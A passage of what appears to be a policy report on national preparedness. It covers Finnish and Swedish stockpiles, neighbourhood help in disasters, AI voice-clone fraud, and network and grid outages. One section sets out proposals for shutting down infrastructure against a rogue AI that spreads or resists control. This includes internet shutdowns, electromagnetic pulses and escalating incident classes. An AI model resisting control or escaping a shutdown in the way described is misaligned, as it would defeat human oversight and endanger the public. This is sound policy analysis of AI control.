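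Finland may have avoided some of this carelessness by saying little about its reserves. Many Finns hardly knew that the country held several months of grain, fuel and medicine, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*, and the authorities ask households to keep at least three days' food and water at home. A reserve cannot make people careless if they have never heard of it, but they are also unlikely to protest if a government cuts its budget.

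### The cost and pace of rebuilding in Sweden

The Swedish government decided in 2015 to resume planning for war. Progress was slow for years, partly because the government did not make clear what each agency had to achieve or by when. Short-term and irregular funding also made it hard for agencies to plan and recruit, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Sluggish expansion of civil defence* (2025). The work sped up substantially only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Carl-Oskar Bohlin, the minister for civil defence, writes in the defence ministry's supply strategy, *Nationell strategi för försörjningsberedskap*, that the rebuilding had very scant resources until then.

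Sweden is now spending much more on civil defence, with a budget of about SEK 12.9 billion (around €1.2 billion) in 2026 that will reach SEK 19.4 billion by 2028. Most of this goes to areas other than food, such as hospitals, electricity and telecommunications. The budget for food and farm stockpiles rose from SEK 50 million in 2025 to SEK 575 million in 2026.

Setting up grain stores in Sweden has taken months. The Board of Agriculture opened its first tender on 15 October 2025 (Jordbruksverket 2026), and by June 2026 it had stores in the four northernmost counties (Jordbruksaktuellt, *Beredskapslager på plats i norr*). The state owns the wheat and pays companies to store it and rotate it through their normal business, much as in Finland. The board started in the north because the region from Dalarna upwards has about 14% of the population but grows only 3% of the grain. It planned to seek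 stores for the other regions after the summer, and then to buy fertiliser.

Sweden could afford to match Finland's nine-month grain reserve. Swedes use about 726,000 tonnes of grain a year for food, so nine months' worth is roughly 545,000 tonnes. At SEK 2,500 a tonne, one of the prices in the Board of Agriculture's estimates, the grain would cost about SEK 1.4 billion. Storing it would add around SEK 160 million a year. The government has allocated SEK 2.1 billion to food and drinking water for 2026 to 2028, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *New package for stronger civil defence* (2025), although that money must also pay for other supplies. A reserve of animal feed would cost far more, because livestock eat over three times as much grain as people do.

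Building the storage may take longer than finding the money. The grain trade's association expects construction to take 10 to 20 years, while an association of grain growers thinks silos are fairly quick and cheap to build. Both have an interest in the answer, since the traders want to protect their export business and have the state pay for any new buildings, and the growers see storage contracts as a source of income. The actual time probably depends on how much grain the state wants to store and what it is willing to pay.

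| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Food grain | Nine months' use, in April 2026 | First stores in four northern counties, in June 2026 |
| Medical supplies | Compulsory stocks of about 1,400 medicines in 2020 | Regions and municipalities must hold stocks from January 2027 |
| Main source of money | Energy fee, about €66 million in 2026 | State budget, with about €52 million for food and farm stocks in 2026 |
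| Work with companies | Standing committees that never stopped | New forums, mostly since 2022 |

Other parts are further behind, including emergency construction and repairs, which are needed to keep the roads to warehouses usable. In March 2025 the auditors pointed out that nobody in central government had overall charge of this work. Eighteen months later the government was still preparing to restore the wartime repair organisation, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen förbereder återupprättandet av Sveriges bygg- och reparationsberedskap* (2026).

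Sweden also has to decide how long its reserves should last. The government wants the country to be able to cope for at least three months if a war in Europe seriously disrupts society. The Board of Agriculture considers three months too short for grain, because a farmer who misses a harvest has to wait a year for the next. Per Becker, who helped develop a new framework for assessing food preparedness, worries that Sweden may be concentrating on visible measures and neglecting what makes them work, such as a fair division of costs (Swedish Defence University's *How Sweden's food preparedness can be strengthened* (2026)).

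### Why Finland's reserves survived

Geography is the simplest explanation for why Finland and Sweden chose differently. Finland has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and depends on shipping through the Baltic Sea. Miika Ilomäki, a specialist at the Finnish agency, credits geography, climate and history for the country's attitude to preparedness (Ilomäki (2025), in *Finland is ready for the next crisis*). The Soviet collapse and EU membership can't explain the difference alone, because both countries experienced them. Finland's government had more reason than Sweden's to doubt that the danger from Russia had gone for good.

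The two countries also justified their stores differently. Swedish planners reviewed the military threat every few years, and once they ruled out an invasion, the stores lost their main purpose. The Finnish act of 1992 covers the economy and people's livelihoods in any exceptional circumstances, as well as national defence, so it was still relevant after a calm decade on the border.

A law cannot maintain a reserve by itself. The 1982 act that obliges Swedish companies to take part in planning stayed in force while Sweden ran down its reserves, but it had little effect because the state had largely stopped planning.

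Separate funding probably helped Finland more. Because the fee went into its own fund, a finance minister could not simply move the money to schools or roads. Finland set up the agency during a severe recession, so spare cash is not the explanation. Even so, the fee's yearly revenue almost halved after inflation between the early 2000s and 2025, and it no longer covered the cost of storage. One likely cause is that the state charged a fixed amount per litre or kilowatt-hour, which loses a third of its value in 20 years if prices rise by 2% a year. The state also collected the fee mainly from fossil fuels, which Finns are using less.

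On 1 April 2026, a new Finnish act increased the fee and moved most of it to electricity (National Emergency Supply Agency, *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply*, 2026). The agency expects to receive about €92 million in 2027 (National Emergency Supply Agency, *Funding*). This money can refill the fund, but nearly all of the fund's roughly €2 billion is in goods rather than cash. In an emergency, the government can let the fund borrow up to €600 million.

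Finland also runs regular national defence courses, where managers, politicians and officials learn about preparedness together. People who have attended the courses or sat on the committees know what the country would lose by closing them, and they can speak up. But the courses may be a result of existing support for preparedness, since a country that already takes it seriously is more likely to hold them. Some Finns were still laughing at stockpiling in 2018.

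Two countries are too few to show which of these causes mattered most. A government that wants to protect a reserve can copy Finland's fee, broad legal purpose and committees, but not its border with Russia. Sweden's new stores will be a partial test of these causes. They depend on the yearly budget, and their funding grew because of a war, so they may be most vulnerable to cuts after several peaceful years.

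### What a reserve against AI failure would hold

A tax office or an insurer whose AI system had failed would need people who could do the work, the records to do it with, and someone with authority to change the rules until the system was back. Reserves of grain and masks would be little help.

The principle of constant use behind wheat reserves could also apply to people's ability to work without AI. The state could pay organisations to have some of their staff do part of their ordinary work without it. If 1,000 people each did this for ten days a year, the total would be 10,000 working days, or about 45 full-time jobs. The real cost would be lower, because they would still get work done, only more slowly. As with any refresher training, staff should spread the ten days over the year.

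Officials could use the old Swedish plans for companies as a model for finding these people. They could ask each essential organisation how much of its service it could provide without AI and which staff it would need, then pay for training or openly accept the risk. They would also have to check for people on more than one list, because a retired claims handler who has promised to help three insurers could help only one if all three lost the same AI service.

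The records would include recent lists of patients, claimants and suppliers, and the written rules that staff followed before the AI system arrived. Organisations would need to keep them offline and replace them regularly, because the lists go out of date, as stockpiled masks do. The copies would contain private information, so staff would have to guard them and destroy old ones when replacements came.

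Emergency authority is easier to assign in advance than during a crisis. In both Finland and Sweden, the government decides when to release the emergency grain. In an AI failure, named officials would need the power to order a system shut down, borrow staff from other organisations, postpone legal deadlines and decide which cases come first. Sweden's civil defence agency is drawing up general principles in 2026 for setting priorities when resources run short. These could be a starting point, although officials would need to practise using them.

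Neither country appears to keep a reserve of this kind, and no other government has widely publicised one. Finland has the most promising foundations for one. In 2026 its supply organisation is setting up a Digital Society sector, with four new pools for digital services alongside the existing media pool. The director general of its supply agency acknowledges that the country's growing dependence on AI and automated systems makes it more vulnerable.

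The agency already surveys essential companies about their defences against cyberattacks. It interviewed a record 140 of them for its latest survey and found that their abilities had not improved since 2022, although cybercrime had increased. It could use the same interviews to ask how long each company could operate without its AI systems, and how many of its current staff have ever worked without them.

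## Neighbours and trust in disasters

In the first hours of a disaster, before stored grain arrives, people mostly depend on whoever lives nearby. Social scientists use the term social capital for the networks, shared norms and trust that let people cooperate, and many think it saves lives. This is hard to test because neighbourhoods with strong ties usually also differ in other ways, such as wealth and age.

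### Two pairs of neighbourhoods in Chicago

In mid-July 1995 the temperature in Chicago reached 106°F (41°C), and the humidity made it feel like 126°F (52°C). In one week, 739 more people than usual died in the city. Almost three-quarters of the victims were over 65, and many died alone, often in cheap hotels or one-room flats.

To find out why some neighbourhoods lost far more people than others, the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared North Lawndale with the area next to it, Little Village. Both had similar elderly populations, with roughly similar shares living alone or in poverty. But according to *Hot in the City*, Healy's (2005) review of Klinenberg's book, 19 people died in North Lawndale (40 per 100,000) and three in Little Village (4 per 100,000). At North Lawndale's rate, Little Village would have lost about 30 people, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

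Klinenberg thought street conditions explained the difference. North Lawndale had lost more than half its population between 1970 and 1990. It had empty lots, few shops and a lot of violent crime, and many older people were afraid to leave home. Little Village had busy shopping streets, where older residents could rest in an air-conditioned shop and knew people they could ask for help.

North Lawndale was 96% Black and Little Village was 85% Latino. Klinenberg rejected the common explanation that Little Village had fewer deaths because Latino families were closer. Some older people in Little Village had lived there since before it was Latino and did not share their neighbours' language, yet they did not die in such large numbers as people in North Lawndale. Three of the ten areas with the lowest death rates were overwhelmingly Black.

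He later compared a second pair of neighbourhoods, which did not have the ethnic difference of the first. Englewood and Auburn Gresham are next to each other, and both were poor and mostly Black. CNU's *Safety and community* gives death rates of 33 per 100,000 in Englewood and 3 per 100,000 in Auburn Gresham. Auburn Gresham still had small shops that drew older people out of their homes.

Two pairs are a small sample, and Klinenberg chose them because their death rates differed. Healy contrasts this method with that of government epidemiologists, who matched 420 victims with 420 similar people who had survived. He also notes that Chicago had a milder heat wave a few weeks later, when city agencies responded much better and very few people died. If a competent city government could prevent most of the deaths, neighbourhood life may matter most when officials fail.

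### Shops mattered more than stated trust

Christopher Browning and three colleagues tested the idea across the whole city by linking deaths in the heat wave to data on each neighbourhood's income, crime, businesses and "collective efficacy", the extent to which residents trust, help and feel responsible for one another.

More people died in the heat wave where businesses were run-down or boarded up and most of the remaining ones were bars and liquor stores, according to Ohio State University's *Heat Waves Kill In Areas Without Businesses To Draw Out Elderly* (2006). Crime, fear of crime and graffiti had weaker links with the deaths. In the July weeks the researchers checked from other years, the same neighbourhoods did not have higher death rates. Browning, one of the researchers, suggested that staying indoors was sensible in an ordinary summer, because the streets were unsafe, and became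 dangerous only in extreme heat.

The comparison with other years rules out some alternative explanations, such as generally worse health in declining areas, but not all of them. If people in those areas had fewer working air conditioners, for example, that too would have mattered only in the hot week.

Browning's team had found that people in poor neighbourhoods generally did better where collective efficacy, which includes trust among neighbours, was high. In the heat wave, however, older people in such neighbourhoods fared no better. Browning thought neighbours would have helped if they had known how much danger the elderly were in. Klinenberg considered the new findings valid, according to HealthDay's *Killer Heat Waves Do Discriminate*.

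Heat kills people at home, out of their neighbours' sight, and some AI failures would be just as hard to notice. If an automated system wrongly stopped a frail man's care visits, the family next door might be willing to help but not know he needed it. A shopkeeper who sees him every day would notice when he stopped coming. On this evidence, routine contact is more useful than goodwill in a slow or hidden emergency.

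### Who pulled people out of the rubble in Kobe

The earthquake that struck Kobe on 17 January 1995 destroyed or badly damaged about 250,000 buildings and buried tens of thousands of people. In the worst areas the telephones did not work, so residents ran to police and fire stations to ask for help. At one police station, 30 to 40 people crowded the front desk. Rescue crews often failed to reach the address they had set out for because people stopped them on the way and begged them to dig somewhere else.

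Writers on disasters usually quote survey-based figures from the disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata. According to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, he estimated that about 35,000 people could not free themselves. Neighbours rescued about 27,000 of them, and more than 80% of these survived. Police, firefighters and soldiers pulled out 7,900, more than half of whom were already dead.

Other estimates vary widely because nobody recorded what neighbours did, so the results depend on researchers' assumptions. In *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake*, Murakami, Takemoto and Sakamoto took the number of people killed and injured in Kobe City, assumed that all of them had been trapped, subtracted the rescues that official bodies had recorded, and credited the rest to residents. When they assumed that only half of the injured had been trapped, the residents'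 share fell from 67% to 45%.

| Estimate | Freed by family, neighbours and other residents | Freed by police, firefighters and soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Kawata, people who could not free themselves | 77% | 23% |
| Murakami and colleagues, all the injured trapped | 67%, plus 5% by volunteer fire corps | 28% |
| Murakami and colleagues, half the injured trapped | 45%, plus 9% by volunteer fire corps | 47% |
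| Survey by a fire-science association | 63%, while 35% freed themselves | 2% |

The survey in the last row, which Kashiwa City cites in its advice to residents, probably understates the work of rescue teams because people who died could not be surveyed. In the survey, relatives freed 31.9% of those trapped, and friends or neighbours freed 28.1%. Some of the rescues in Kobe that people credit to community spirit were therefore made by family members in the same house.

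Even the lowest figure means that untrained people did almost half the rescues. They probably saved a higher proportion of the people they reached because they started at once, and survival fell over the following days. They also had easier cases. Firefighters spent an average of 115 minutes at each detached wooden house and 200 minutes at each concrete or steel building, and kept recovering bodies after most of the survivors were out.

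Neighbours have an advantage over the other fallbacks that depend on people because their number grows with the area affected. When an earthquake damages twice as many streets, about twice as many neighbours are on the spot. The number of Waymo's remote assistants and Ukraine's repair crews did not grow with the emergency.

Neighbours in Kobe used car jacks, saws and hammers to rescue people, and they cut through the bamboo and rope inside mud walls with kitchen knives. One fire service gave all its rescue equipment to residents. Many rescuers had only their bare hands, and some had to leave trapped people behind when fire reached them. *Study of Past Significant Earthquake Search and Rescue Activities from Damaged Houses* (Yotsui, Katayose and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs these rescues from firefighters' records and a survey of residents. Yotsui and colleagues conclude that many of the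 rescues were dangerous for people without training, and they are developing a course for the public.

Local knowledge helped rescuers as much as physical strength. Police and firefighters relied on relatives and neighbours to tell them where people were likely to be buried. Before the earthquake, local governments had given some volunteer fire corps lists of people who lived alone. In Hokudan, a small town close to the epicentre, volunteers and residents had finished the rescues and accounted for everybody before 5 p.m. that day.

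Neighbours can do less when AI fails than in a natural disaster, because few of the tasks an AI failure disrupts need only strength and local knowledge. They can't reconstruct a hospital's records or approve a benefit claim, but they can visit someone whose alarm has stopped working, lend cash when payments fail and carry a message to a clinic.

### The tsunami of 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that killed more than 18,000 people. Along much of the coast, residents had 40 minutes or more to get to high ground. Many older people could not get there alone, and neighbours carried some of them on their backs or drove them.

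Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, compared 133 towns, cities and villages, where the share of residents killed ranged from zero to 10%. Wave height, social capital and support for the party that had long governed Japan all strongly affected the death rate. But they had no direct measure of trust for each town, so they used the crime rate, which can also be low because the population is older, richer or more rural.

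Ye and Aldrich (2019), in *Substitute or Complement*, tried to separate these factors. They studied 561 flooded neighbourhoods with an average of about 1,400 residents. Their index of social capital combined the number of community centres, non-profit organisations, and public facilities such as libraries and gyms per 1,000 residents. They controlled for the wave's height, the distance to the nearest mountain, the share of older people and several other variables, and they grouped neighbourhoods by residents' education and jobs.

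An extra point on the index was associated with a death rate 0.26 percentage points lower, against an average of 2.3%. Nearly all of this benefit was in neighbourhoods of low social status, where the difference was about 0.7 points, and among people over 65, where it was about 0.5 points against an average death rate of 4.6%. Younger people and better-off neighbourhoods did not benefit measurably. The pattern makes sense, because people who have a car and can walk well do not need a neighbour's help to reach high ground. *How social infrastructure saves lives*, which also covers the 2011 disasters, similarly links places where people meet to fewer deaths among the elderly.

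The number of community centres per resident is a rough measure of friendship. The highest figure was 45 per 1,000, which a hamlet of 22 people would reach with a single centre. On this measure, the hamlet would have 30 times the social capital of a district of 2,000 people with three centres. A centre on high ground might also have saved lives by giving people somewhere to flee to, even if nobody had made friends there. The result for older people was clear in only one of the five statistical models, and the others gave imprecise estimates.

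Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, followed 860 older residents of the coastal part of Iwanuma who, by coincidence, had answered a questionnaire about their social lives seven months before the disaster. Thirty-three of them died on the day. After adjusting for age, health and distance from the sea, people who met friends had about twice the odds of dying as those who met none. With so few deaths, the true figure could be anywhere from half to eight times the odds.

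It is unclear whether sociable people were in more danger, but the study found no evidence that their ties protected them on the day of the disaster. One explanation is that they stayed to help others or waited for help themselves. In a government survey of people in the disaster area, 15% of those who lived with grandparents had been unable to evacuate, compared with 8% of others.

Both results can be true. Someone who goes back for an elderly neighbour may save her but die himself, so social ties can benefit a neighbourhood while putting some of its residents at risk. The benefit was clearer over the next three years, when survivors who had met friends before the tsunami were about half as likely to die as those who had met none. Part of that difference may be because healthier people find it easier to go out.

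### Rumours after the 1923 earthquake

Neighbours who trust each other also pass on falsehoods. On 1 September 1923 an earthquake struck the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo and Yokohama. The earthquake and the fires that followed killed about 105,000 people. Telephones were dead and most of Tokyo's newspaper offices were in ruins, so people got their news from one another. Within hours they were spreading false rumours that Koreans, many of whom had come from Japan's colony to work as labourers, were setting fires, poisoning wells and planning an uprising.

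Local men armed with swords, clubs and bamboo spears formed vigilante groups and set up checkpoints. They made passers-by repeat Japanese phrases that Koreans found hard to pronounce and killed many who failed, including Chinese people and some Japanese from other regions. Soldiers and police also killed people. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred to more than 6,000. A Japanese government panel concluded in 2008 that the killings accounted for between one and several per cent of all deaths in the disaster, or at least about 1,000 people.

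Officials made the rumour more convincing. On 3 September the Home Ministry sent regional governors a message saying that Koreans were setting fires. Residents took the official warnings as confirmation, while the police treated residents' reports as evidence, so each reinforced the other's belief. Some vigilante groups formed at officials' request.

A few people refused to go along. Tsunekichi Okawa, the police chief in Tsurumi, sheltered about 300 people in his station while a crowd outside demanded that he hand over the Koreans. According to a well-known account, he drank from a bottle that the crowd said contained poison while they watched.

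### When a friend stops a falsehood

Okawa stopped the rumour because he checked it, while the vigilantes trusted each other without checking. Friends are a good safeguard when they have first-hand knowledge or go and look. If a false message reaches ten neighbours who each check it independently, with a 30% chance of exposing it, the chance that all ten miss it is less than 3%. If only the first checks and the other nine rely on him, the chance is 70%, and people are then hearing the false message from ten neighbours who seem reliable.

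Jackson's advice to check an AI system's output with trusted people works only if those people check for themselves. Friends are most useful on local matters. A neighbour can say whether the bridge is open but probably knows no more than anyone else about a leaked recording of a minister. AI can produce a different version of a rumour for each street, with local names and photographs, making it look as if several people have seen the same thing.

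A fraudster can use AI to impersonate a friend or relative. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners real and cloned voices. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Recognising a grandson's voice on the telephone is therefore no longer good evidence that he is calling.

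Seeing familiar faces on a video call is also weak protection against fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong suspected fraud when he received a message about a secret payment. He then joined a video call with what looked like his finance director and several colleagues, and dropped his suspicion because he recognised them. All of them were fakes, and he paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

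The usual advice is to check through a channel the caller does not control. In December 2024 the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word. The table compares four such checks.

| Check | Why it can work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ring back on a number you already have | The fraudster does not answer | The network is down, or a thief has the relative's phone |
| Ask for a family code word | Copying a voice does not reveal it | Someone has forgotten it or typed it into a message |
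| Ask about a shared memory | Few outsiders know the answer | The answer is on social media |
| Ask another relative | Fraudsters usually demand secrecy | The relative has had the same false call |

The evidence for these checks seems to consist mainly of reasoning and single cases. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive had doubts about a call from someone who sounded exactly like the chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The case shows that a personal question can work for an alert person with time to think, but not how many frightened grandparents would remember to ask one.

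A bank could test whether people remember to use a family code word in an emergency. It could help several hundred willing families agree on one, stage emergency calls at some point in the next year, and record how many people asked for the word. Calling the relative back is easier to remember because it requires only a correct telephone number, so it is probably the better habit to teach first. In a blackout, people would have to knock on the relative's door instead.

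### How solidarity and memory fade

Neighbours help most just after a disaster. The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris interviewed older people in Kentucky before and after severe floods in 1984. People received a lot of help at first, but later felt they had less support to count on than before the floods. Support declines as helpers, many of them victims themselves, get tired. Families also move away, and neighbours quarrel over who got more aid. In later work on two American hurricanes, Kaniasty and Norris found that people who had received a lot of help were more likely to keep believing they could count on support.

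Thousands of mutual aid groups formed in Britain in the spring of 2020 to bring shopping and medicine to people who were isolating. Many of their volunteers were on furlough or working from home. If planners preparing for a months-long AI failure relied on membership lists from that spring, they would overestimate how much neighbours could help in weeks when most people had to go to work.

Memories of danger last longer than the surge of help, but they also fade. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, examined 1,293 settlements founded in central Europe over nine centuries, which included seven extreme floods. For about one generation after each flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the second generation built closer to the river again. The researchers concluded that the memory depends on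 living witnesses.

Public memory of the Kobe earthquake is fading. Before the 30th anniversary, the Japanese Red Cross surveyed 1,200 people across Japan, and *Great Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake* reports that 10.7% knew nothing about the earthquake. About 70% of these were under 40. Nearly four in ten respondents did not connect the earthquake with 17 January, even though Japan holds its disaster-prevention and volunteering day on that date.

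False alarms can weaken the memory of a disaster much faster. In February 2010 officials in Iwanuma issued the highest tsunami alert and residents evacuated, but no wave reached land. Another alert two days before the 2011 tsunami was also a false alarm. Aida and colleagues think these experiences made some people slower to leave when the real wave came. Families who receive staged calls or repeated warnings about AI fraud could become careless in the same way, so organisers should hold few drills and tell people afterwards what they did well.

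### What governments have managed to build

Governments have been better at preserving networks than at creating them. After the 2011 tsunami, some Japanese towns assigned temporary homes individually, often by lottery, while others moved neighbours together. According to research that Ye and Aldrich cite, people who moved as a group kept more of their ties, while those placed among strangers risked losing them. Iwanuma moved most of its survivors with their neighbours and put their housing within a block of a large hospital. Aida and colleagues think this may explain why people who had lived near the sea were no more likely to die in the following three years than those who had lived inland.

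Relocating neighbours as a group costs little more than relocating them separately, and this measure has the best evidence behind it. Its direct counterpart in ordinary administration is keeping local offices open. An agency that closes an office and sends its clients to an app saves money but removes a place where people met and where staff noticed who had stopped coming.

Creating ties is harder. Japan has tried several programmes, including community centres that older people run themselves and a local currency in the town of Onagawa. Members of one centre gained wider networks and more confidence, but no disaster has yet tested whether programmes like these save lives. Japanese cities also encourage neighbourhood disaster groups and drills. In Sendai, a survey published the year after the tsunami found that about 18% of people over 65 had often attended drills, compared with about 6%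 of those aged 20 to 64, who would have to carry older people unable to escape on their own.

In Inside Climate News' *30 Years After Chicago's Deadliest Heat Wave*, Klinenberg credits Chicago with progress on cooling since 1995 but says it has done little about deeper problems such as segregation. He says officials have known for decades which neighbourhoods need help and have not provided it.

The Kobe lists of people living alone are a cheaper model, and they do not require neighbours to become friends. In an average neighbourhood in Ye and Aldrich's data, about 420 of the 1,400 residents were over 65. If one in five of them lived alone, 17 volunteers could visit them all in an evening, with five doors each. Monthly visits would work best, because residents would recognise the volunteers and the list would stay up to date. Officials would have to limit who could see the list, since a fraudster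 with a voice-cloning program could also use it.

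## Living through a deliberate shutdown of networks or power

Neighbours would matter a great deal if a government deliberately shut down networks or electricity. Some researchers propose doing so as a last resort against an AI system that nobody can control. No government has done this to stop an AI system, so the nearest evidence comes from outages with other causes, in Tonga, Canada, Iran, Spain and Portugal.

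### Proposals for cutting off an AI system

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options the United States might use alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the system down or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through.

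He found none of them reliable. The pulse could wreck electricity grids while doing little to equipment inside solid buildings, and other nuclear powers might take it for a first strike. The specialised AI programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

The internet has no single off switch. Governments could order the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, shut down the main servers that turn website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the main address servers are American, but stored copies of the addresses would keep many websites reachable for about a day. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect everything in time, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active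 or planned submarine cables. He concludes that governments would have better options, including local and national ones, if they planned together before a crisis.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also covers those smaller measures, and sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure officials would have to restrict. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two works are not entirely independent.

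| Class | Extent | If an AI system resists control | If AI systems run out of control by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Isolate the system and watch it closely | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Important parts of the infrastructure | Divide or shut networks and deny computing power | Emergency orders from regulators |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated between countries |

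Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a falling stock market, for accidents in which many AI agents trade or allocate resources faster than people can follow. If an AI system resisted, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the danger was over. He expects Class 2 measures to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

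### Why officials would need to know that people could cope

Gruetzemacher argues that officials should use certain measures only when an incident threatens at least roughly as much harm as the measures would cause. If a shutdown would itself be a catastrophe, officials will hesitate to order one even when they should. Making a shutdown survivable therefore makes it a more credible option.

A simple inequality captures the argument. Let *H* be the harm the AI system would do if nobody stopped it, *C* the harm from the shutdown, *e* the chance that the shutdown works, and *p* how confident officials are that the threat is real. Acting does less harm than waiting if

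*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

Suppose *H* is 100 on some scale and the shutdown has an 80% chance of working. If the shutdown itself would cause 60 units of harm, officials need to be more than 75% sure that the threat is real. If stores of food and medicine reduce that harm to 20, they need to be only a little more than 25% sure. Evidence usually builds up over time, so the stores would let them act sooner.

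Gruetzemacher names food, medicines and power supplies as priorities. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. Finland built its grain and fuel stores for wars and blockades, but they would also help in an AI shutdown.

His argument does not apply to automatic circuit-breakers, which work without anyone's permission. He also suggests that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is speculative, because it assumes that such a system would weigh the threat much as a human opponent would.

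A lower threshold for ordering a shutdown also makes unnecessary ones more likely. Officials who act when they are only 25% sure a shutdown is needed will be wrong about three times in four. Even a survivable shutdown does harm, and after a few false alarms the public might refuse to cooperate with a necessary one.

### Acting too late, and acting without a telephone

A shutdown could also come too late. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide what to do, and that officials may be unable to verify a threat quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes late detection and people's dependence on AI among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Stockpiled food helps with the dependence but does not speed up detection.

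The Iberian blackout shows how little time people may have to respond. Only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the disconnection of the peninsula's power lines to France and Morocco, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Spanish operators had equipment that could hold the voltage down, but they had to switch it on by hand. A minute before the collapse, only about 58% of its capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest. Failures that fast need the automatic response that Bainbridge called for.

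Some fallbacks also need the network that officials would be cutting. Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate the rest of the response without the internet. British benefits staff used telephones when their website was down, and Irish hospital staff used mobile phones. A broad network shutdown could disable both.

### Losing the network in Tonga, Canada and Iran

On 15 January 2022 an undersea volcano erupted near Tonga, a Pacific country of about 100,000 people. The eruption broke the only submarine cable linking Tonga to the rest of the world and another linking its main islands. To find out what had happened, foreign governments relied for several days on surveillance flights and a few satellite phones, and Tonga sent navy boats to its outer islands.

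Satellite links restored limited international calls in Tonga within a week of the volcanic eruption. A repair ship reconnected the international cable on 22 February, 38 days after the eruption, but the outer islands waited more than a year for their cable to be repaired. Tonga had signed a contract for a satellite backup after an earlier break in 2019, but because of a dispute with the supplier, the link was not in service when the volcano erupted.

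Satellites could carry Tonga's most urgent traffic because the country has so few people. The same capacity would give a country of 50 million people one five-hundredth as much per person.

On 8 July 2022 a faulty change to the core network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, cut off more than 12 million customers. Most got their service back after about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country because Interac, the network that handles them, depended on Rogers. Shops could still take cash, and many could take credit cards.

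Some Rogers customers could not reach 911, although other companies' networks were working. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so their phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another network. Rogers' engineers had also lost the connection they normally used to manage the network, and many of them relied on Rogers for their own phones. Some needed competitors' SIM cards before they could work together on the repair.

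Interac later added a second supplier, and Canada's large telecoms companies agreed to carry one another's emergency calls in a major outage. Both steps provide a backup if one company fails, but they would not help if the government shut down every company's network.

Iran's shutdowns are the closest parallel because officials cut the connections on purpose. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, the government blocked nearly all international internet traffic for about a week. It had spent years building a domestic network, so many banks and local services kept working while foreign websites and messaging apps did not. In January 2026, during more protests, the government cut international traffic again and also disrupted telephone calls. Access returned gradually over several weeks. The government imposed another long shutdown after war broke out at the end of February.

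A government that prepares a domestic network in advance can cut its links abroad for weeks and keep some essential services running. But in past shutdowns, online businesses lost their customers and families lost touch with relatives abroad. The shutdowns also hid killings of protesters and made it harder to count the dead. Any government that builds a way to shut down networks for use against AI could use it in the same way, so the law would need to specify who may order a shutdown, how long it may last, and who can end it.

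### Restarting the grid in Spain and Portugal

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, which affected more than 50 million people. Voltage had risen too fast, and power stations disconnected one after another to protect their equipment. The next day Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack, and ENTSO-E later found several interacting causes.

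Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity from outside to start. Engineers begin with stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones, in a procedure called a black start. Each station supplies a small area, or island, and they connect customers gradually so that demand matches supply. They then join the islands together. After the blackout in Portugal and Spain, operators could also draw on power from France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from ACER, the EU's energy regulator.

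Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts failed, but that Spain had eight islands running by 3.30 p.m. Portugal's transmission network was back at 12.22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m. Customers also had to wait for their local lines. Some got power back at around 5 p.m., four and a half hours after the failure, and the last waited about 22 hours.

The crews in Ukraine had a live network to reconnect to, and Spain and Portugal had neighbours with power. In an international Class 2 shutdown, every country might have to restart its grid from its own power islands. The final report recommends compulsory black-start tests every three years or after important equipment changes, according to Digital Substation. These tests can show whether the equipment works, but the engineers would need to practise more often.

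### What people had while the power was off

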